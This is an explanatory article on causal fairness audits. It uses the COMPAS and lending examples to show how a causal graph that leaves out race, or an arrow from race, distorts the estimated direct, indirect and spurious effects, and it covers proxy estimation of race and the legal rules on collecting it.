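# Causal discovery in fairness audits: what is lost when a simple causal graph leaves out race or another relevant variable

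## What a causal fairness audit measures and why it needs a graph

A fairness audit examines how a decision, score or other result differs between groups of people, such as racial groups. In a causal fairness audit, the auditor also tries to find out how much of the difference race itself causes, by which routes, and how much has other causes. The main tool is a causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. Experts can draw the graph by hand, or an auditor can learn it through causal discovery, a group of methods that infer the arrows from data, from a language model's knowledge of the variables, or from both. Learned graphs often have few arrows for their number of variables, which makes them easy to read. But a graph that is missing an arrow from race can give a wrong estimate of race's effect, sometimes exactly zero.

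### One gap, several explanations

Much of the research uses court records from Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used COMPAS, a commercial risk score from Northpointe, in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as medium or high. ProPublica's methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives counts for 7,214 defendants. Among them, 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants had a medium or high score.

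Several explanations could account for that 24-point gap. The score may respond to race or to a proxy for it. Black defendants may have longer criminal records, partly because of heavier policing. The groups may also differ in age, and ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. Black defendants also reoffended more often in these data, as measured by new arrests within two years (51% against 39%).

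ProPublica's reporters controlled for these factors in a regression and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This is evidence that age and record don't explain the whole gap. But the regression doesn't measure race's whole influence, because holding prior offences fixed removes any part of the gap that arises through them. If policing lengthened Black defendants' records, that part should be included in the total. An auditor can't tell from the regression whether policing had this effect.

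An auditor who knows only the gap in admission rates between men and women cannot tell whether a university discriminates directly by sex. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives two models that produce the same gap in a stylised version of the admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, where men are 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted than women. In the first model, the university ignores sex, but men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, and applying there raises the chance of admission by 70 points (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In the second, the choice of department has no effect and the university discriminates directly, so being male adds 14 points to the chance of admission.

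### Setting a variable and observing it

Most causal graphs in this field are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which every edge is an arrow and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. When an auditor studies the link between two variables, the position of a third variable in the graph matters a great deal.

A confounder is a common cause of the two variables being studied. Hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and the number of sunburns, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect, such as the wet road through which rain lengthens braking distances. A collider is a variable that two others cause. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. Even if these faults are unrelated, among cars that will not start, those with a good battery are more likely to have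 an empty tank. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between otherwise unrelated causes. An auditor who wants to measure the whole effect of race therefore adjusts for confounders but not for mediators or colliders, and cannot tell them apart without a graph.

Adjustment is needed because observing a variable differs from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among people who have the value x. Setting is usually written with the do-operator, so P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution that would result if everyone were given that value. In the graph, setting X means deleting the arrows into X, since its usual causes no longer determine its value.

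Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give an invented example in which the observed disparity differs from the causal effect. An automated system that decides which teachers to fire is suspected of punishing those whose classes were weak at the start of the year. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start out strong, and half are in poor ones, where 80% start out weak. The neighbourhood also affects firing, so it is a confounder. The observed firing rate is 5.8% both for teachers with weak classes and for teachers with strong ones, so a simple comparison shows no disparity.

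Inside the rich neighbourhoods, however, a teacher with a weak class faces a 25% chance of dismissal, against 6.75% with a strong class. Few teachers are in that position, so the overall rate hides it. In the poor neighbourhoods the figures are 1% and 2%. To find the effect of setting the class level, the auditor gives each neighbourhood its share of the whole population, one half, whatever the class:

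Weak class: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 25% = 13%

Strong class: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6.75% = 4.4%

The effect of a weak class is 8.6 points, and the observed gap was zero.

### Total, direct, indirect and spurious effects

Let X be the sensitive attribute, the characteristic under audit, with values x₀ and x₁. Let Y be the outcome and W the mediators. In the COMPAS case, x₀ means White, x₁ means non-White, and Y = 1 means a prediction of high risk.

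The total effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute moves from x₀ to x₁, along all causal routes together:

TE = P(Y = 1 | do(X = x₁)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = x₀))

The formula compares two hypothetical populations that the causal model describes, so, as Plečko and Bareinboim note, it has a definite meaning even though nobody proposes to set a person's race.

The direct effect is the part that bypasses the mediators, and the indirect effect the part that passes through them. To separate them, one imagines a mixed case. Let Y(x) be the outcome a person would have with the attribute at x, and let Y(x₁, W(x₀)) be the outcome with the attribute at x₁ but with the mediators at the values they would have taken under x₀. For COMPAS, this is a defendant whom the system handles as non-White but whose criminal record is the one a White person would have had. The natural direct effect is then

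NDE = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1) − P(Y(x₀) = 1)

and the natural indirect effect is

NIE = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) = 1) − P(Y(x₁) = 1)

The first formula holds the record fixed and changes only the direct influence of race. The second changes only the record, from the one the person would have as non-White to the one they would have as White. Because this change runs in reverse, from x₁ to x₀, the indirect effect is subtracted: TE = NDE − NIE.

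What remains of the gap is spurious, meaning that it comes from confounding and not from any effect of the attribute. For a group x, the spurious effect is the difference between giving everyone the value x and looking at the people who have it already:

SE(x) = P(Y(x) = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The pieces add up to the observed disparity:

P(Y = 1 | x₁) − P(Y = 1 | x₀) = NDE − NIE + SE(x₀) − SE(x₁)

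With the coding above, a positive gap means that non-White defendants more often get a high-risk prediction. A negative indirect effect means that swapping in the White record would lower the risk, and it widens the gap because it is subtracted from the total. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the protected group's rate of a good outcome from the privileged group's, so a positive number always means discrimination against the protected group. It also defines the indirect effect in the forward direction. Two audits can therefore reach the same conclusion about a system but report effects with opposite signs.

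Even with the right graph, a measured effect of zero can be misleading because opposing effects can cancel. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's invented examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half the applicants are young, so the two gaps cancel and the natural direct effect of sex is zero. The women in this example tend to be younger than the men, and the direct effect computed for women alone is 3.6 points against them. For young applicants alone, it is 20 points against women. A total effect can also be zero when a direct effect and an indirect effect have opposite signs and cancel.

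### Sorting the variables: the Standard Fairness Model

A full causal graph requires a decision about every pair of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the Standard Fairness Model, that asks for much less. The auditor sorts the variables into four groups:

| Group | Meaning | COMPAS variables |
|---|---|---|
| X, sensitive attribute | The characteristic under audit | Race (White or non-White) |
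| Z, confounders | Variables that X does not affect but that may vary with it | Age, sex |
| W, mediators | Variables that X may affect | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of the charge |
| Y, outcome | The result in question | Reoffending within two years, or the prediction of it |

Arrows run from X and Z to both W and Y, and from W to Y. A double-headed arrow between X and Z shows that race and age are associated in Broward County, but not why. The template has no other double-headed arrows, which means it makes the strong assumption that no unmeasured factor confounds other pairs of variables, such as prior offences and the risk score.

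Given the sorting, the data are enough to estimate the effects. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) estimated them for COMPAS in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, both for Northpointe's predictions and for actual reoffending. Their version of the formulas evaluates the direct and indirect effects for White defendants and has a single spurious term, so the gap equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect minus the spurious effect. All figures are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

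| Effect | Predictions | Adds to the gap | Actual reoffending | Adds to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 ± 2.96 | +6.0 | −0.08 ± 2.59 | −0.1 |
| Indirect | −7.73 ± 1.53 | +7.7 | −5.06 ± 1.24 | +5.1 |
| Spurious | −3.75 ± 1.58 | +3.8 | −3.17 ± 1.53 | +3.2 |
| Sum | | 17.5 | | 8.2 |

The sum of 17.5 points is close to the 16.9 that ProPublica's counts give for the same comparison. It is smaller than the 24 points above because the non-White group includes Hispanic, Asian and other defendants as well as Black ones. The largest share of the 17.5 points runs through the criminal record and the charge. The direct effect is striking because it appears in the predictions but not in the reoffending, so if the graph is right, the score contains a penalty for race that the defendants' later conduct does not reflect. "Direct" means only that the effect bypasses the three listed mediators;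 it could still pass through a variable missing from the graph.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) finds that White defendants reoffend 2.6 percentage points less often than the whole population would if everyone's race were White. Age accounts for about 85% of this spurious difference, and sex accounts for the rest.

The split matters in law because different doctrines apply to different parts. Disparate treatment, the use of a protected characteristic in the decision, corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact concerns rules that look neutral but harm one group, with an exception, called business necessity, for factors that a legitimate purpose requires. Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a test. An effect should be zero in the predictions unless business necessity covers it, in which case it should be as large as it is in reality. They imagine a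 court that accepts only age and sex as grounds for distinguishing defendants. COMPAS then fails on the direct and indirect effects but passes on the spurious effect, where predictions and reality do not differ significantly. If the court also accepted prior offences, it would have to decide whether an indirect effect of 7.7 points in the predictions is too large, given that the indirect effect in actual reoffending is 5.1 points.

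Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in this template, arrows within the confounder group Z or within the mediator group W make no difference to the population-level effects. For example, it does not matter whether juvenile offences lead to prior offences, so long as both are in W. A graph can therefore be much simpler than the truth and still give the right population-level effects. But each variable must be in the right group, because moving one from Z to W changes which part of the gap counts as an effect of race.

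### Where the graph comes from

Most causal fairness measures start from a graph that someone has supplied. This is Binkytė and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work, because auditors usually don't have the graph in practice. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observational data almost never determine the answers to "what if" questions without further assumptions, so data alone cannot replace the graph. Experts can supply those assumptions, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cautions that they may disagree with each other. There are also a huge number of possible graphs, about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ DAGs for ten variables according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026).

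Hence the appeal of causal discovery, which comes in four main forms:

- **Independence tests.** Algorithms such as PC and FCI check which variables become independent when others are held fixed, and keep only the graphs that fit the answers.
- **Scores.** Algorithms such as GES search for the graph with the best score on a statistical criterion, typically one that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity.
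- **Continuous optimisation.** These methods express the ban on cycles as a smooth equation, so that, as *Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (2025) describes, gradient descent can find the graph.
- **Questions to a language model.** The auditor gives the model the names and descriptions of the variables, such as "sex" and "income", and asks which causes which.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) raises the objection that a language model used to propose a causal graph has learned to predict patterns in text, which is not the same as having evidence about causes. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) warns that in an audit, a false link to a sensitive attribute can lead to an unjustified finding of discrimination. Auditors can use a learned graph in the Standard Fairness Model just as they would an expert's. *Auditing Path-Specific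 Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) does this with heart failure data, sorting the variables once by an expert graph and once by each learned graph.

Independence tests cannot always identify the correct causal graph, however much data is available. Valério and colleagues use an example with two variables, nationality and income, in which local people earn 0.2 more than immigrants on a scale from 0 to 1. The graphs "nationality → income" and "income → nationality" both imply that the variables are associated, and neither implies an independence that a test could check. They therefore form an equivalence class, a set of graphs with the same implied independences. But an audit would find a total effect of nationality on income of 0.2, the whole observed difference, under the first graph and zero under the second. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as the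 fact that people usually have a nationality before they have an income.

A third variable causes the same problem in a less obvious way. Binkytė and colleagues compare two graphs that differ in the direction of one arrow, between the attribute and a third variable that also affects the outcome. If the arrow points towards the attribute, the third variable is a confounder and the auditor must adjust for it. If it points away, the variable is a mediator and the total effect is the observed gap. For the fired teachers, the same data give an effect of 8.6 points if the variable is a confounder and 5.8 − 5.8 = 0 if it is a mediator. Common sense settles that case, since a school does not change neighbourhood when its classes get weaker. It helps less when algorithms differ on whether an arrow exists, as they did on COMPAS for a direct arrow from race to reoffending.

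### What a missing arrow means

Plečko and Bareinboim point out that a causal graph's assumptions lie in the arrows it lacks. An arrow from race to prior offences only *allows* race to have a direct influence, and the data may still show that it has none. Leaving the arrow out is the stronger claim, because it asserts that race has no direct influence on prior offences rather than leaving the question open.

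If the graph is missing the only path for an effect, the audit will therefore report that effect as zero, regardless of the data. Suppose an algorithm returned a COMPAS graph with no arrows from race to juvenile offences, prior offences or the charge. An auditor using it would report an indirect effect of zero, where the fuller graph gives 7.7 points. If race had no edges at all, every effect of race would be zero, and so would the spurious part, although the 17-point gap would remain in the data. A graph can also leave out variables. If it leaves out prior offences, the report will not cover the path through them, and a reader may well conclude that no such path exists.

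A zero that comes from a missing arrow looks the same as an estimated zero, but it has no interval because nobody estimated the effect. The direct effect of race on actual reoffending, −0.08 ± 2.59, is an estimate, and its interval allows for an effect of about two and a half points in either direction.

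## Choosing the variables and deciding what race stands for

A causal graph can only contain variables that someone chose to include, so choosing the variables is the first step at which an audit can leave out race. The auditor must also decide what "race" stands for, because that determines which other variables count as its effects.

### Three ways race goes missing

Many datasets do not include race. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives two common cases from the United States. Lenders are not allowed to collect it for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers lack it for most of their members because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination if they disclose it. The auditor then has to estimate race from other variables, bring in a second dataset or ask a sample of people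 their race.

In other audits the organisation has data on race, but the auditor leaves it off the list of variables, perhaps because the system under audit doesn't use it. Race then becomes a hidden common cause of the variables it influences. Suppose race affects both where people live and how often the police stop them, and neither affects the other. Without race on the list, the two remain associated whatever else the auditor holds fixed, and an algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes will tend to join them with an edge. Nothing in the graph shows the reader that race is missing. The auditor can easily fix this by restoring the column and running the algorithm again.

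Even when race is included as a variable, the algorithm may return a graph with no path from race to the outcome. The graph then implies that race has zero effect, and a reader can easily mistake that zero for an estimate. The auditor has the data needed to check it and can compute the raw gap between groups, test each missing arrow, and see whether the arrows return with a larger sample or a weaker complexity penalty.

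### Estimating race from surname and address

The best-known substitute for unrecorded race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. The calculation has three steps:

1. Look up the surname in census tables, which give the share of its bearers in each racial group.
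2. Look up the address, and find what fraction of each group's national population lives in that area.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group, and rescale the products so that they add up to one.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's census tract is home to 3 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 100,000 of the country's white residents. Multiplying the surname and tract figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%. The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent within each racial group.

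To turn these probabilities into a disparity, the auditor usually sets a threshold, gives each person the label of any group whose probability exceeds it, and drops everyone who gets no label. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows with a toy example how this can exaggerate a gap. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has 30 and 70. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. With address as the only proxy and a threshold of 50%, everyone in the rich neighbourhood is labelled advantaged and everyone in the poor one is labelled disadvantaged, so the estimated gap is 100 points.

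In the other example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In the rich neighbourhood, it approves 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 70% of advantaged ones. In the poor neighbourhood, it approves 30% and 20%. The advantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. The thresholded estimate of this gap is 46 points.

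The error arises because address predicts race and is also correlated with approval. In the first example, the estimated race label carries the same information as neighbourhood. If an auditor gave that label to a discovery algorithm as "race", no amount of data could separate an effect of race from an effect of neighbourhood.

Chen and colleagues propose dropping the threshold and counting each applicant towards each group in proportion to the probability that they belong to it. This gives exactly 40 points in the first example. In the second it gives 18.4 instead of 10, because neighbours of different races have different approval rates and the weights don't account for that. With large samples, the weighted estimate will be right if race and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy values.

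They then tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race, using census tract as the only proxy. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants, and the error tended to grow with the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, it left 63% of applicants unclassified. Weighting understated the gaps. These data lack surnames, so the errors may differ in size with BISG itself.

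### What two separate datasets can establish

Kallus and colleagues treat unrecorded race as a problem of combining data. One dataset holds outcomes and proxies, and another, such as the census, holds proxies and race, but nobody can match the individuals in the two. Within a neighbourhood the auditor knows what share of people belong to each group and what share got a loan. The overlap between the two is unknown, and it can only lie within limits:

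max(P(A) + P(Y) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and Y) ≤ min(P(A), P(Y))

In the second lending example, 70% of residents in the rich neighbourhood belong to the advantaged group (A) and 73% get loans (Y), so between 43% and 70% are advantaged and get loans. In the poor neighbourhood the shares are 30% and 27%, so the overlap is between 0% and 27%. Across both neighbourhoods, the advantaged group's approval rate could be anywhere from 43% to 97%. Since half of all applicants get a loan and the groups are equally large, the other group's rate falls from 57% to 3% as the advantaged group's rate rises. The gap could therefore be anything from −14 to +94 percentage points. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing link between the two datasets.

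The range shrinks to a single number if the proxies predict either race or the outcome perfectly. In the first lending example, everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, so the two datasets establish the gap of 40 points. Assuming that race and outcome are independent among people with the same proxy values also reduces the range to a single number. In a lending audit, though, this assumption rules out the possibility that the lender treats neighbours of different races differently. Kallus and colleagues consider it unrealistic for proxies as limited as surname and address. Chen and colleagues point out that it does hold when a model makes the decision and the proxies include all the model's inputs.

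Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications and obtained wide ranges for the gap. Each range contained both the true gap and zero. Proxies worked better for a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Among 4,891 patients, genetic variants predicted both race and dose well, and the ranges were much narrower.

These limits apply only to the observed disparity. A causal audit must also estimate how race relates to each confounder and mediator, and the same gap in the data affects each estimate. Asking even a small random sample of people for their race can help, because it shows directly how race, the proxies and the outcome are related.

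*Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) has the more modest aim of finding which recorded variables are affected by unrecorded race, using complaints about unfair decisions. If nearly all the complaints concern one racial group, race hardly varies among them. Two variables that race influences, such as postcode and writing style, may then be associated in the full data but independent among the complaints, a pattern that independence tests can detect. The method fails for a pair if people relied on both variables when deciding what to flag, because the complaint is then a collider. The method lists proxies for race but does not measure the disparity between racial groups.

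### Rules on collecting race

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists racial or ethnic origin among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. In 2026 the EU widened the exception for bias testing through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new Article 4a, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk AI systems "exceptionally process" special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

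According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may also process such data, but only when strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the GDPR otherwise unaffected. The National Law Review reported that, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data-protection bodies asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

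An auditor in the EU therefore has to show why the test needs race itself. A good argument is that proxies produce wide ranges.

In the United States, whether a lender may collect race depends on the product. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act authorises mortgage lenders to collect it. For other consumer credit, Chen and colleagues described a general ban in 2018, with an exception for lenders who ask applicants to volunteer their race and use the answer only to check compliance. An auditor should check the current regulation before relying on that exception, since federal policy has changed. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. This weakens the pressure on companies to measure disparities, although an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

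### A race-blind model and a race-blind audit

An organisation may have good reasons to keep race out of a model that makes decisions, but that alone does not justify leaving race out of the audit. A risk score with no race input can still depend on race through prior offences. If the auditor lists every input of such a model as a mediator or a confounder, the auditor can confidently leave out a direct arrow from race to the score, because the model's design rules one out. Any effect of race then runs through the inputs, and measuring it requires data on race.

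The legal tests need those data too. According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022), the usual "but-for" test in discrimination law is whether a person would have had a different outcome but for the protected characteristic. The paper adds a test of whether the outcome would have differed but for the algorithm. This second test compares the total effect of the protected characteristic on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's predictions.

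Studies of medical risk models show what an audit with race data can find in a model that leaves race out. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients of a Californian health organisation who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other racial and ethnic groups. They built four models of this risk. The first left race out, the second included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage, the third let race alter the weight of every predictor, and the fourth used a separate model for each group.

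A patient counted as high-risk if the predicted risk of recurrence exceeded 5%. This threshold is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The table compares the model without race to the model with race and its interaction with stage. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Error | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Largest gap |
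|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed recurrences, race left out | 3.1 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Missed recurrences, race included | 7.9 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| False alarms, race left out | 69.1 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 5.6 |
| False alarms, race included | 64.1 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 81.9 | 17.8 |

Including race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group but increased false alarms in those groups. It also made the predictions for Black patients better calibrated, meaning that predicted risks matched observed ones more closely. However, the gap in false alarms tripled, and the confidence intervals for the two gaps in missed recurrences overlap heavily. The model without race also had the higher estimated clinical benefit for Black and white patients at this threshold.

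Later work on breast cancer found a clearer drawback to leaving out race. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used records of 931,186 women to test the removal of race from a model that guides how often women have screening. Among women screened every year, predicted risk fell to 0.61 times the observed risk for Black women and rose to 1.28 times for Asian women. Both ratios were 1.00 with race in the model, though a model with a term for each group will tend to match group averages on the data used to fit it. The original model classed 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk, but the model without race classed only 47.5% that way. A standard measure of how well the model ranks patients hardly changed, from 0.682 to 0.677, so an audit based only on that measure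 would have missed the problem.

Neither study estimates a causal effect of race. Race improves these predictions because it carries information about other factors, such as unequal access to care, and a causal audit has to identify those factors.

### Can race be a cause?

Paul Holland argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, which he summed up as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a person's race. If a Black defendant had been white from birth, so much of that person's life would differ that it is unclear who is being compared with whom.

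Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that most causal fairness models assume that nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute and that the background factors behind each variable are independent. Together these assumptions imply *ignorability*, meaning that the values other variables would take under a given race are independent of a person's actual race, as if race were assigned at random. For sex and law school admissions, ignorability means that if the men who applied had been women from birth, they would all still have gone to college and taken the entrance test, and their grades would have had the same distribution as those of the women who did apply.

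That is hard to believe if society steers women away from law. Even if sex is random at birth, it need not be random among applicants, and the dataset contains only applicants. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because the assumption is even less plausible for race. The COMPAS data have the same problem, since they contain only people the police arrested. If race affects who gets arrested, arrest is a collider, and it has the same value in every row of the data. The Standard Fairness Model relaxes ignorability a little by letting race vary with age and sex for unexplained reasons, but it still treats race as random among people of the same age and sex.

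One reply to the objection that race cannot be manipulated is to change what the variable measures. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), James Greiner and Donald Rubin replace a person's race with race as a decision-maker perceives it. An experimenter can manipulate perception, for example by changing the name on a job application. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow divide race into components such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. Some of these can change, so researchers can study the effect of a single component, either by exposing decision-makers to a racial cue or by comparing members of the same group who differ in that component.

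Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject the usual graph for a different reason. *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) is about sex, but the argument also applies to race. Anyone who uses a causal graph assumes that one arrow can be changed without changing the rest of the system. Drawing sex as a node with arrows to its effects therefore treats it as a trait that exists apart from those effects and would keep its meaning without them. In their view, many of the supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, just as being heavily policed may be part of what it is to be Black in an American county. A relation of that kind is not causal, so the graph has no separate cause for an auditor to vary.

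Naftali Weinberger argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that experiments with names manipulate a signal of race, so they can detect discrimination without settling what race is. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson had earlier suggested interpreting some estimates for race as the disparity that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of a mediator such as income. This interpretation doesn't require imagining anyone as a different race.

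These views sort the same variables differently. For the COMPAS predictions, Plečko and Bareinboim's figures show how much the choice matters:

| What "race" stands for | Role of prior offences | What becomes of the 17.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| A social position from birth | Mediator | 13.7 points are an effect of race and 3.8 are spurious |
| Race as perceived when the defendant is scored | Confounder, because the record already exists | 6.0 points are an effect of race and 11.5 are spurious |
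| One component, such as neighbourhood | Mediator, if the component affects policing | The data lack the component, so there is no estimate |
| A status that unequal policing helps to make up | Part of race itself | No causal split is possible |

The direct effect in the original analysis is 6.0. This becomes the total effect once the juvenile record, prior offences and charge are all reclassified as confounders.

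Perceived race suits an audit of how an official or a system treats the people it deals with. It is too narrow for an audit of whether a score passes on the results of unequal policing, because it takes the record as given. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is most damaging to the indirect effect, which requires a non-White defendant with a White person's record. An auditor who accepts the objection can still follow VanderWeele and Robinson and interpret the 7.7 points as the amount by which high-risk predictions for non-White defendants would fall if their records resembled those of White defendants of the same age and sex. Strictly, the figure applies to a group with the same mix of ages and sexes as the White defendants.

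### Listing the variables before looking at the data

An auditor who sorts the variables after seeing the results can, even without meaning to, choose the roles that give a convenient answer. It is safer to write the list first, in this order:

1. Name the decision, the moment when it happens and how people came to be in the dataset.
2. State what race stands for and who recorded it. Khor and colleagues' data drew on membership records, preferred language and birth certificates, which need not agree with what a patient would say.
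3. List everything that plausibly affects the outcome, including all inputs to the system under audit, whether or not the dataset has it.
4. Give each variable a role and a reason, using time order where possible.
5. Mark the mechanisms that nobody measured, and note which measured variables each one would influence.

For COMPAS, with race as a social position from birth, the list might begin like this:

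| Variable | Measured? | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex | Yes | Confounders | Race does not change them, but the groups differ in age |
| Juvenile and prior offences, charge | Yes | Mediators | Police and prosecutors may respond to race |
| Neighbourhood, income | No | Mediators | Race may affect both, and both may affect the record |
| Intensity of policing | No | Mediator | It may raise both prior offences and new arrests |
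| The arrest that led to the scoring | Same for everyone | Collider | Race and conduct may both affect it |
| Risk score, new arrest within two years | Yes | Outcomes | The audit compares them |

The row on policing conflicts with the Standard Fairness Model, which assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both a mediator and the outcome. The auditor learns this before running any algorithm and can look for a measure of policing, such as stops per resident in each area.

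The list should also describe how well each variable was measured in each group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares a race-blind model of colorectal cancer risk with one that can weight family history differently for Black participants. If doctors record family history less reliably for one group, "no family history" means something different for that group, and a single node in the graph hides the difference. If people disagree about a variable's role, as they may with prior offences, the auditor can settle on two versions of the list in advance and run the audit on both.

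## How leaving out a variable changes the estimated effects

How much leaving out a variable distorts an audit depends on the variable and its place in the causal graph. In a linear model, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, a short formula gives the exact error in the estimated effect.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose an outcome Y depends on two variables, V and U:

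Y = aV + bU + noise

The noise is unrelated to V and U. An analyst who has data on both can recover a and b by regression. An analyst who leaves out U and regresses Y on V alone gets the slope Cov(V, Y) / Var(V). Replacing Y with the right-hand side of the equation turns this into

a + b × Cov(V, U) / Var(V)

The fraction is the slope from a regression of U on V, which is the average difference in U between people who differ by one unit of V. The bias in V's coefficient is therefore the effect of the omitted variable U on the outcome times that slope.

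The bias is zero if U has no effect on Y, or if U and V are uncorrelated. Otherwise V's coefficient includes part of U's effect. Collecting more data does not reduce the bias, because the bias does not depend on sample size.

### Race, education and a score

Let race R be 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. Education E and a score Y follow these equations, in which the noise in education has a variance of 1:

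E = −R + noise

Y = 2E − 3R + noise

The direct effect of race on the score is −3. Moving from R = 0 to R = 1 also lowers education by one unit, and each unit of education adds two points to the score, so the indirect effect is −1 × 2 = −2. This indirect effect is measured forward, from R = 0 to R = 1, so it is added to the direct effect rather than subtracted as in the COMPAS figures, giving a total effect of −5. Nothing confounds race in this example, so the observed gap is also −5.

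The formula uses two slopes. Race has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, education has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and their covariance is −0.25. The slope of education on race is −0.25 / 0.25 = −1, and the slope of race on education is −0.25 / 1.25 = −0.2.

Now suppose an algorithm that penalises complexity deletes the arrow from race to the score. The auditor estimates each arrow by regressing a variable on its causes in the graph, so the score is regressed on education alone. The coefficient of education becomes

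2 + (−3) × (−0.2) = 2.6

The estimated direct effect is now 0, the indirect effect is −1 × 2.6 = −2.6, and the total is −2.6. Of the three points of direct effect, 0.6 are now counted as part of the path through education and 2.4 are missing from the estimate. The share counted as indirect is one fifth, which is the squared correlation between race and education. With a closer proxy for race, such as neighbourhood in a segregated city, that share would be larger. An organisation that relied on this graph would expect the whole effect of race to disappear if both groups had the same education, but this would remove only two points and leave three.

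If the algorithm instead deletes the arrow from race to education, the auditor still regresses the score on both variables and gets the right coefficients, −3 for race and 2 for education. But the graph has no path from race to the score through education, so the estimated indirect effect is 0 and the estimated total effect is −3.

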